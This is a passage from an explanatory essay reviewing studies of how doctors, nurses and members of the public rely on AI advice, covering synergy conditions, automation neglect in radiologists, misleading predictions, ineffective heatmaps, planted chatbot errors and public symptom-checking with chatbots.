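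This objection is strongest against the 2024 framework, in which people can only choose between their own answer and the AI's. The later work is more flexible. In one example from Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a doctor sees an AI's risk score and decides whether to order a biopsy. The doctor gets 1 point for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary one and 0.5 for not ordering one, so the score no longer depends on agreeing with the AI. But the 0.5 was chosen only for illustration, and a real evaluation would need doctors and patients to say how bad an unnecessary biopsy is.

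## Diagnosticians who keep a wrong answer when the AI is right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, tallied the answers from seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's, and worked out what the tallies must show for synergy to occur. Four of the seven studies showed no synergy. Campagner and colleagues suspect that a strong AI makes doctors less likely to correct it, but their own counts suggest a different problem, because the doctors lost points mostly by keeping wrong answers when the AI was right.

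### Eight reliance patterns

Each of the three answers (the doctor's first, the AI's and the doctor's final one) is right (1) or wrong (0). The three digits, in that order, form one of eight possible reliance patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in a study of radiologists who judged lesions on MRI scans of the knee.

| Pattern | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both right, doctor stays with the answer | 947 |
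| 110 | Both right, doctor changes to a wrong answer | 11 |
| 101 | Doctor right, AI wrong, doctor keeps own answer | 202 |
| 100 | Doctor right, AI wrong, doctor switches | 21 |
| 011 | Doctor wrong, AI right, doctor switches | 46 |
| 010 | Doctor wrong, AI right, doctor keeps own answer | 238 |
| 001 | Both wrong, doctor changes to the right answer | 1 |
| 000 | Both wrong, doctor stays with the answer | 82 |

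Pattern 100 is overreliance and pattern 010 is underreliance. Campagner and colleagues use some confusing labels, such as "beneficial over-reliance" for 011, in which a doctor takes good advice. Their framework treats every diagnosis as a choice between two answers, so in patterns 110 and 001 the doctor changed an answer that the AI had agreed with.

In the table, the radiologists' first answers were right in the four patterns that begin with 1, a total of 1,181 of 1,548 decisions (76%). The AI was right in 1,242 (80%), and the radiologists' final answers were right in 1,196 (77%). With the AI's help, the radiologists gave 15 more right answers than before, but still 46 fewer than the AI.

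### What synergy requires

Campagner and colleagues state two conditions, human correction and algorithmic correction. Human correction holds when the AI is more often wrong than right in cases where the doctor overrides it (101 occurs more often than 010). Algorithmic correction holds when the doctor's first answer is more often wrong than right in cases where the doctor switches to the AI's answer (011 occurs more often than 100). Their main theorem is that, for doctors who never change an answer that the AI shares, synergy occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

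The proof is a subtraction. The final answer is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Two patterns appear in both lists and cancel out. The same steps work for the doctor's first answer, which gives

final − AI = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110)

final − doctor = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110)

If doctors never change an answer they share with the AI, the last bracket is zero and only the two conditions remain. If they sometimes do, synergy requires both totals to be positive, which is the theorem's most general form. For the knee scans, the first total is (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46 and the second is (46 − 21) + (1 − 11) = 15.

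The theorem is arithmetic, so it holds whatever doctors are thinking and can't explain why they override the AI. It does show which decisions lose the team its lead. When the AI is more accurate than the doctors and they keep the answers they share with it, that lead depends entirely on how well they correct the AI, as it did for the hotel moderator.

### Seven clinical studies

The first four rows of the next table are the studies without synergy. The accuracy figures come from the tallies by Campagner and colleagues, and the last two columns show the number of switches divided by the number of chances to switch.

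| Task | AI | Doctor alone | AI alone | Final | Right AI answers adopted | Wrong AI answers adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46 of 284 (16%) | 21 of 223 (9%) |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 173 (41%) | 12 of 83 (14%) |
| Endoscopy: risk of bleeding | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 75 of 485 (15%) |
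| Endoscopy: inflamed small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 184 of 534 (34%) | 61 of 397 (15%) |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 38 of 47 (81%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 174 of 519 (34%) | 141 of 635 (22%) |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) |

In all four studies without synergy, doctors were more likely to adopt a right answer from the AI than a wrong one, so they could somewhat tell good advice from bad. Their final answers were also better than their first ones. But when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the study, even though it was right 56% to 68% of the time.

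Across these four studies, doctors kept a wrong answer 1,339 times when the AI was right and gave up a right answer 169 times when the AI was wrong. They had more chances to make the first mistake, but they also made it more often when they had the chance, 66% of the time compared with 14% for the second. A doctor who kept a wrong answer was not necessarily careless, but over hundreds of disagreements, always siding with the AI would have produced more correct answers.

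On the heart tracings, the final answers were correct 30 fewer times than the AI's in 840 decisions. The shortfall was 288 in 5,149 for bleeding risk and only 21 in 4,480 for the inflamed small bowel, a difference that could easily be chance. The small-bowel doctors would have overtaken the AI if they had accepted 22 more of the correct answers they rejected. The knee radiologists needed to accept 47 more, which would have meant taking about a third of the AI's good advice instead of a sixth. Both calculations assume that the doctors would not also have accepted more bad advice, but they probably would have.

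### Is a strong AI a trap?

Doctors corrected the AI's errors in the three studies where they were better than the AI, but failed to do so in the four where the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can suppress the doctor's part in the decision, so that doctors stop catching its errors.

If that had happened, doctors in the four failed studies should have given up many right answers. They kept 91% of them on the knee scans and about 85% in each of the other three studies. In the successful studies, doctors kept 90% on the spinal X-rays, 78% for colitis and only 64% for colorectal lesions. Doctors who worked with the stronger AI systems therefore kept their right answers at least as well as most of the others. Human correction can fail because doctors give up too many right answers when the AI is wrong (101 is too small) or keep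 too many wrong answers when the AI is right (010 is too large). The failed studies had the second problem.

A better AI also makes the condition arithmetically harder to meet. In the earlier example, a person judged advice equally well in two tasks but achieved synergy only with the weaker AI. The colitis and small-bowel studies show the same effect. Doctors took 34% of the AI's right answers in both studies, and those in the colitis study were more easily misled by its wrong ones. Yet only the colitis study showed synergy. Its doctors were more accurate than the AI, so their habit of keeping their own answers helped.

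The colitis doctors also improved on cases where the AI had agreed with their first answer. They changed 52 of these answers from wrong to right and only 15 from right to wrong, which accounts for 37 of the 70 right answers they gained. The AI's advice doesn't obviously explain these changes, and a second look at the same case might have been enough.

In the other two successful studies, doctors took most of the good advice. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions also accepted 36% of the wrong advice, the highest share of the seven studies, but still achieved synergy. The gain of 9 percentage points in the spinal X-ray study looks the most impressive, but it comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

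The comparison also mixes simulated and real AI. All four failures involved a simulated AI, with answers prepared for the experiment, while two of the three successes involved a real one. Doctors may respond differently to scripted errors than to real ones. The tasks and the doctors also differed between studies. In addition, the paper's numbers of readers and cases imply 1,440 decisions on knee scans, 420 on heart tracings and 84 on spinal X-rays, but its tallies add up to 1,548, 840 and 288. Repeated readings might account for part of this. To test the dominance trap properly, researchers would have to vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the doctors and cases the same.

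The right remedy depends on what is going wrong. To protect human judgment, Campagner and colleagues suggest, among other things, making doctors answer before they see the AI's advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. But doctors already answered first in all seven studies, and in five of them they rejected more of the AI's right answers than they accepted. *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), the original study of the knee scans and heart tracings, found that doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first. They were also more accurate that way than either doctors or the AI alone. This fits the prediction that people stick to an answer once they have given it. But because these doctors recorded no first answer, nobody can count how often they changed their minds, or in which direction.

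### 227 radiologists and a chest X-ray

A yes-or-no diagnosis shows whether a doctor switched, but not how much weight the doctor gave the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured that weight in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first version 2023) by asking 227 professional radiologists for probabilities. The study used CheXpert, an AI from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays.

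The radiologists assessed cases from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They always saw the X-ray, and depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. Some radiologists assessed different patients in each condition. Others assessed the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. The rest assessed each case first without the AI and then with it.

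Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. A radiologist who disagreed with the five could occasionally have been correct, but the main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

The researchers focused on two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. The AI ranked patients by risk more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. The researchers estimated that perfectly combining the AI's probabilities with a radiologist's would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

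When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their assessments moved 18% closer to the AI's on average, but no closer to the specialists'. They also worked about 4% more slowly. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Assessments improved when the AI's prediction was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when the prediction was uncertain. Assessments also improved when the radiologists had been unsure, and got worse when the radiologists had been confident that nothing was wrong. About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with the AI.

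Ignorance of the AI's abilities doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Before they started, participants read how its performance compared with radiologists', looked at 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate.

### Too little weight

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. The rule works with odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and new evidence multiplies the odds by a number that depends on how much more common that evidence is among patients with the condition than among those without it. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and the researchers described the radiologists' final beliefs as

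log odds (final) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log odds (before seeing the AI)

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. The best-fitting estimates for the radiologists were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. Evidence from the AI that should have quadrupled the odds multiplied them by only about 1.4. The researchers call this automation neglect, as opposed to automation bias, in which people give the AI's evidence more weight than their own.

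The results cannot be explained only by radiologists giving the AI too little weight. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. If the advice changes their decision, the new decision is the one an ideal reasoner would make. The AI would therefore help less than it should, but it would never do harm. In the experiment, it did harm whenever its predictions were uncertain.

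### Counting the same shadow twice

The other mistake is to treat the AI's evidence as independent of one's own. A radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist already has some of the information the AI provides. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect when the signals are correlated. Agarwal and colleagues use a broader term, signal dependence neglect, because the radiologist's and the AI's information can overlap in other ways.

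Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Some X-rays show a suspicious shadow, and the AI estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia for some patients.

| Group | Patients | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Shadow on the X-ray | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| AI gives 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Shadow, and AI gives 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% |

A radiologist sees the shadow and correctly puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. Then the AI gives 30%. The last row shows that the radiologist should lower the estimate to 35%, because the AI has seen the shadow too and 30% is low for a patient who has one.

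A radiologist who treats the AI's score as independent evidence moves their estimate in the wrong direction. The AI gives 30% to 15 of the 100 patients with pneumonia but to only 35 of the 900 without it. That score is almost four times as common among patients with pneumonia, so on its own it looks like evidence for the disease. Starting from 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the radiologist multiplies the odds by 3.9 and arrives at 79%. If the radiologist also gives the AI only about a quarter of its proper weight, as in the experiment, the answer is 59%. Underweighting makes the error smaller, but the estimate still rises when the evidence should have lowered it.

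Similarly, when the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, although the researchers estimated that an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The model that combined both mistakes reproduced this pattern, but a model with automation neglect alone did not.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the assessments by how the second mistake, treating the AI as independent, would move a radiologist's judgment. In 22.5% of them, it would move the judgment in the wrong direction, and the AI's help increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In 25.1%, the direction would be right and the move not too large, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction would be right but the move might be too large, and the error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by their shares, the three changes nearly cancel,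 which is why a useful AI had no average effect.

This is good evidence for the second mistake, though less direct than the evidence for the first. The researchers could not observe what each radiologist had noticed on an X-ray, so they estimated the ideal update from the probabilities that radiologists reported without the AI, and assumed that these captured everything the radiologist and the AI had both seen. They also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. Radiologists readily lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which contradicts a rival explanation the researchers tested, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

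*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of counting shared evidence twice. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision of prior knowledge, of the person's evidence and of the AI's evidence, and let *T* be their sum. If the person assumes independence, the expected loss is

1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

where λ measures how far the evidence overlaps. The AI alone has a loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). If τ₀ is 1 and the other two are both 4, the person and the AI each have a loss of 0.20 alone. Together they have a loss of 0.11 when nothing overlaps, but 0.21 when λ is 1, which in this example means that they have exactly the same evidence. An AI that notices different things from its users is therefore worth more to them than an equally accurate one that notices the same things.

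### Giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, radiologists and the AI should work separately. They propose a version of confidence-based routing in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about, and a radiologist decides most of the others without seeing its prediction.

Two results support withholding the AI's prediction from radiologists. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without its prediction. When it was confident that a condition was absent, its prediction helped them, but the AI alone did better still, and involving a radiologist took extra time.

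The number of cases that should go to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is expensive enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI help. Compared with having radiologists read every case alone, the policy with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading cost.

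Cases would not need to be divided this way if radiologists used the AI's predictions correctly. Seeing a prediction could then only help, and many more cases would go to a radiologist and the AI together. Training might therefore make the division unnecessary, but Agarwal and colleagues tested none beyond their introduction to the AI. They also considered only one condition at a time, and they warn that radiologists who know they are getting the difficult cases may start to read them differently. The dividing line would have to be based on the AI currently in use, since a better model would make confident predictions in different cases.

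### Later evidence on radiologists

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect, so radiologists aren't the only people who make this mistake.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) counted right and wrong answers on 15 findings instead of measuring probabilities on two. By this measure, accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Part of this gain may come from practice, because one group of radiologists always saw the AI on their second reading of a case.

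Martin was mainly interested in who gained. Among radiologists whose confidence was equally well calibrated, the less accurate ones gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. That would make sense if knowing how often they are wrong helps radiologists decide when to listen to the AI. But this result is fragile, because it was not statistically significant with another common measure of calibration, or in the largest of the three groups analysed separately.

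Doctors may also give AI too much weight. In 2024, the Radiological Society of North America reported on a study in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI advice. They seemed prone to rely on the advice too much when it pointed to a specific area of the image. CheXpert gave only probabilities, which may be one reason the radiologists who used it discounted its predictions.

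Experience may also change how much weight doctors give to an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used more than 100,000 scans to follow nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

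Patient mortality did not change, but mortality is an imprecise measure of diagnostic accuracy. The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust an AI they had underrated, or that they had stopped checking it. We can't tell which from the rate of agreement without a record of which flagged clots were real.

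## Nurses and hospital doctors given misleading predictions

In one experiment, nurses and nursing students gave an AI's predictions so much weight that they misjudged patients they could assess easily without it, whereas the radiologists who worked with CheXpert relied on its predictions too little. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The main figures below come from their AI Frontiers article criticising the EU's rules on human oversight, which also describes the study.

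### Ten intensive-care patients

The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each assessed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. The screen always showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. In one condition, participants saw only this information. In the other three, an AI added a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, annotations that marked the relevant data, or both.

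According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. The researchers counted high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others as good performance.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Losses can exceed 100% because the percentages compare shifts in concern with the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and other patients without AI. For example, if nurses working without AI rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 3, the 4-point gap would count as 100%.

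| Invented ratings of concern | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 | 3 |
| Most correct prediction (60% better) | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Most misleading prediction (100% worse) | 3 | 7 |

In the last row, nurses are only as concerned about an emergency as they would normally be about a patient in no danger. The percentages could also describe changes in the difference between the two ratings, in which case a loss of 100% would mean that nurses rated both kinds of patient the same. The first reading better fits the researchers' statement that nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. On either reading, nurses given the worst predictions rated emergencies and non-emergencies about the same or the wrong way round.

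The losses are larger than the gains, but this doesn't prove that bad predictions influence people more than good ones. A nurse who rates an emergency at 7 can go up by only 3 points but down by 7. The better people judge a case alone, the less a good prediction can help and the more a bad one can hurt. The study also had many participants but only ten patients, so the figures for the most misleading predictions depend on very few cases.

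### A red bar over the evidence

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar effect to predictions, but a weaker one. Ohio State University reports that judgment got much worse when predictions were inaccurate, even when the annotated data did not support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

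This result contradicts the hopeful view of explanations, under which the annotations should have helped nurses discount bad predictions. It also gives little support to the view that explanations merely persuade, since the annotations did not significantly strengthen the effect of predictions. The result fits somewhat better with the idea that people check when checking is easy. Annotations showed nurses where to look, but nurses still had to work out what the vital signs meant for the patient, which is harder than noticing that a path crosses a wall.

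The most important result is that nurses got cases wrong that they normally found easy when they saw a misleading AI prediction. The AI struggled with some of these easy cases but did better than the nurses on other cases. Someone who tested the two separately would have seen complementary strengths and might have expected the nurses to catch the AI's errors on the easy cases. Like the people who misidentified woodpeckers after seeing an AI's answer, the nurses had the knowledge to correct the AI but did not use it.

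Morey and colleagues argue that the AI changed how nurses thought about the patients, not that the nurses were lazy or consciously left the decision to it. Their follow-up analyses suggest that nurses could not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. A nurse who has seen a low predicted risk might, for example, interpret a slowly rising heart rate as harmless. That would be a subtler form of automation bias than failing to check the prediction, but researchers cannot tell the two apart from ratings of concern alone. Having nurses rate each patient before and after seeing the prediction would have shown how many sound judgments they gave up, though they might then have clung to their first rating.

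### Testing people and AI together

Morey and colleagues had developed Joint Activity Testing, a method for finding such failures, in 2020. Testers choose increasingly challenging cases from the field in question, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it does badly. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the testers measure its effect on them separately at each level of AI performance. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* explains that tests of individual components often miss brittleness, the collapse of a team's performance in critical situations.

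An invented ward with 100 patients shows why an average is not enough. The percentages in the first and last rows of the table are close to those in the nurse study.

| AI's performance | Patients | Change in nurses' performance | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | +60% | +48 |
| Mediocre | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Poor | 5 | −110% | −5.5 |

The AI improves the nurses' performance by 42.5% on average, but it also leads them to misjudge five patients whom they would have assessed correctly alone. If one of these is an emergency that nurses would normally rate at 7, they rate it at 2.6 with the AI. A hospital that saw only the average would probably buy the AI. If the hospital weighted losses by their severity, the average would become negative once a loss mattered about nine times as much as a gain of the same size. That weighting is plausible when the loss is a missed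 emergency and the gain is a little more concern for a patient the nurse was already watching.

In this example, the AI causes the rare, serious errors that people are there to catch, and the people miss them.

One objection to Joint Activity Testing is that the testers decide how often the AI misleads people. Reporting each level separately partly answers this, because a hospital can apply its own frequencies to the table. However, the severe failures that matter most are rare, so their frequency is the hardest to estimate. Participants may also become suspicious in a test where the AI is often wrong, whereas nurses who have seen 200 good predictions in a row have less reason to check the next one. The test could therefore understate the harm of each error. The test could also exaggerate the danger if readers take the result for the worst predictions as typical of all wrong ones.

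The method is also slower and more expensive than running an algorithm automatically on stored cases. Planning the cases and analysing the results takes expertise, and most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. Morey and colleagues are developing software and a simplified guide so that others can run such tests earlier, before changes to the AI become too costly. They warn against simply fixing the failures a test reveals, because every test misses some and a fix can introduce new ones. They would rather use the tests to help people recognise and recover from unexpected errors.

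### Heatmaps that pointed at bones

The nurses' annotations marked relevant data but didn't show what was wrong with a bad prediction. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that should have revealed the AI's flaws. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

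Each clinician saw up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI predictions. Three came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. In the remaining case, according to The Hospitalist, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague.

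About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so a heatmap that highlights bone gives clinicians reason to distrust the model.

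| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps did not expose the bias well enough to stop it from misleading clinicians. Adding them to the biased model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3 that clinicians lost. These figures are averages over three diagnoses. If the bias affected only one of them, accuracy on that one would have fallen by about 34 points.

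The heatmaps mostly seem to have been ineffective. Unlike the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested on beer reviews, they did not clearly make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately created the kind of case in which Fok and Weld thought an explanation could expose a bad diagnosis, yet most of the harm remained. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the ribs may assume that the map is imprecise, or not realise that it shows why the model predicted pneumonia.

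The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make an AI's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. The heatmaps followed that idea and were a common type of explanation for medical images at the time.

A smaller study also found little benefit from this sort of explanation. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not significant. The surgeons went through the conditions in sequence, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

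The objection about frequency also applies to Jabbour and colleagues' study, in which half of the AI predictions came from biased models. Without heatmaps, the gains and losses average out to a loss of about 4 points. If only one prediction in ten had been biased, and clinicians had reacted in the same way, the average would have been a gain of about 1.5 points. The AI would stop helping on average once about 20% of its predictions were biased. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its own patients resemble the ones on which the model fails, and this may differ between a ward of 80-year-olds and one with younger patients.

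### Does experience protect doctors?

Most participants in the nurse study were students, and experienced staff might be better at resisting bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this with 27 radiologists. Each assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

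| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Morey and colleagues argue that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The mammogram results suggest that experience matters on average, even if it is a poor guide to how an individual will do. The nurse study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show much about the effect of experience.

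The differences in the table overstate the harm from bad suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists would presumably have scored below 79.7% without the good advice. Ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists unusually trusting. That could help explain why they accepted so much bad advice, while the radiologists using CheXpert discounted good advice.

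### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In the experiments on nurses, respiratory failure and mammograms, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, but doctors who use a chatbot can decide whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had this choice. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

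The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could look at recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and use conventional reference sources. Half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three doctors then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

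| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures average over all six cases. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

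The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias. This is plausible, but the doctors recorded no diagnosis before seeing the advice, and no group worked without advice. Some doctors may not have reached the correct diagnosis on their own, in which case they only missed the help that the other group received. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. The EU's Article 14 assumes that people who know about automation bias can correct for it. The trial doesn't settle whether they can, but it makes that assumption look optimistic.

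A later trial tested whether cues could help doctors decide which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again planting errors in the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

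The improvement fits the prediction that people do better when they know where an AI makes mistakes. Only the traffic light could single out a bad recommendation, but the trial tested both cues together, so it did not show which of them helped. The errors in the trial were also easier to detect than those in a hospital would be. Other language models may readily detect an error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they could share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, and a green light on one of those would give doctors another reason to accept it.

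## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

In the trials with planted errors, the advice on each patient was prepared in advance, but someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom has to describe it first, and the advice depends on that description. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK. People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or another source of their choice, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong.

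### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department (A&E) and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

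Between August and October 2024, each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere that searches the web before answering), or a control group. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

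Bean and colleagues had participants list every condition they thought relevant and choose a level of care. They counted the list as right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, and the level of care as right only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
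| Relevant condition: model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition: person's final answer | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |
| Right level of care: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right level of care: person's final answer | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's were. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, which averaged 43%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

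The chatbots therefore produced no augmentation over ordinary searching, let alone synergy. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions.

### Where the information went

The first three rows of the table show that relevant conditions were lost at two points. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average, but in conversation they did so only 69% of the time. People then named one in at most 34.5% of their final answers, so in roughly half or more of the conversations where the model had mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer left it out.

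A rough calculation shows how much each loss matters. If people had told the models everything but still kept only half of the relevant suggestions, they would have scored about 47%, about the same as the control group. If they had described their symptoms as they actually did but listed every condition the model mentioned, they would have scored 69%, because there was no penalty for listing wrong ones.

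People had some reason not to copy all of the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. People's final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models alone and the people using them. A list of conditions counted as correct if any one of them matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well have named more than the users' average of 1.33. Only one answer was allowed for the level of care, and there the gap was much narrower, with the models alone right 56% of the time and users about 43%.

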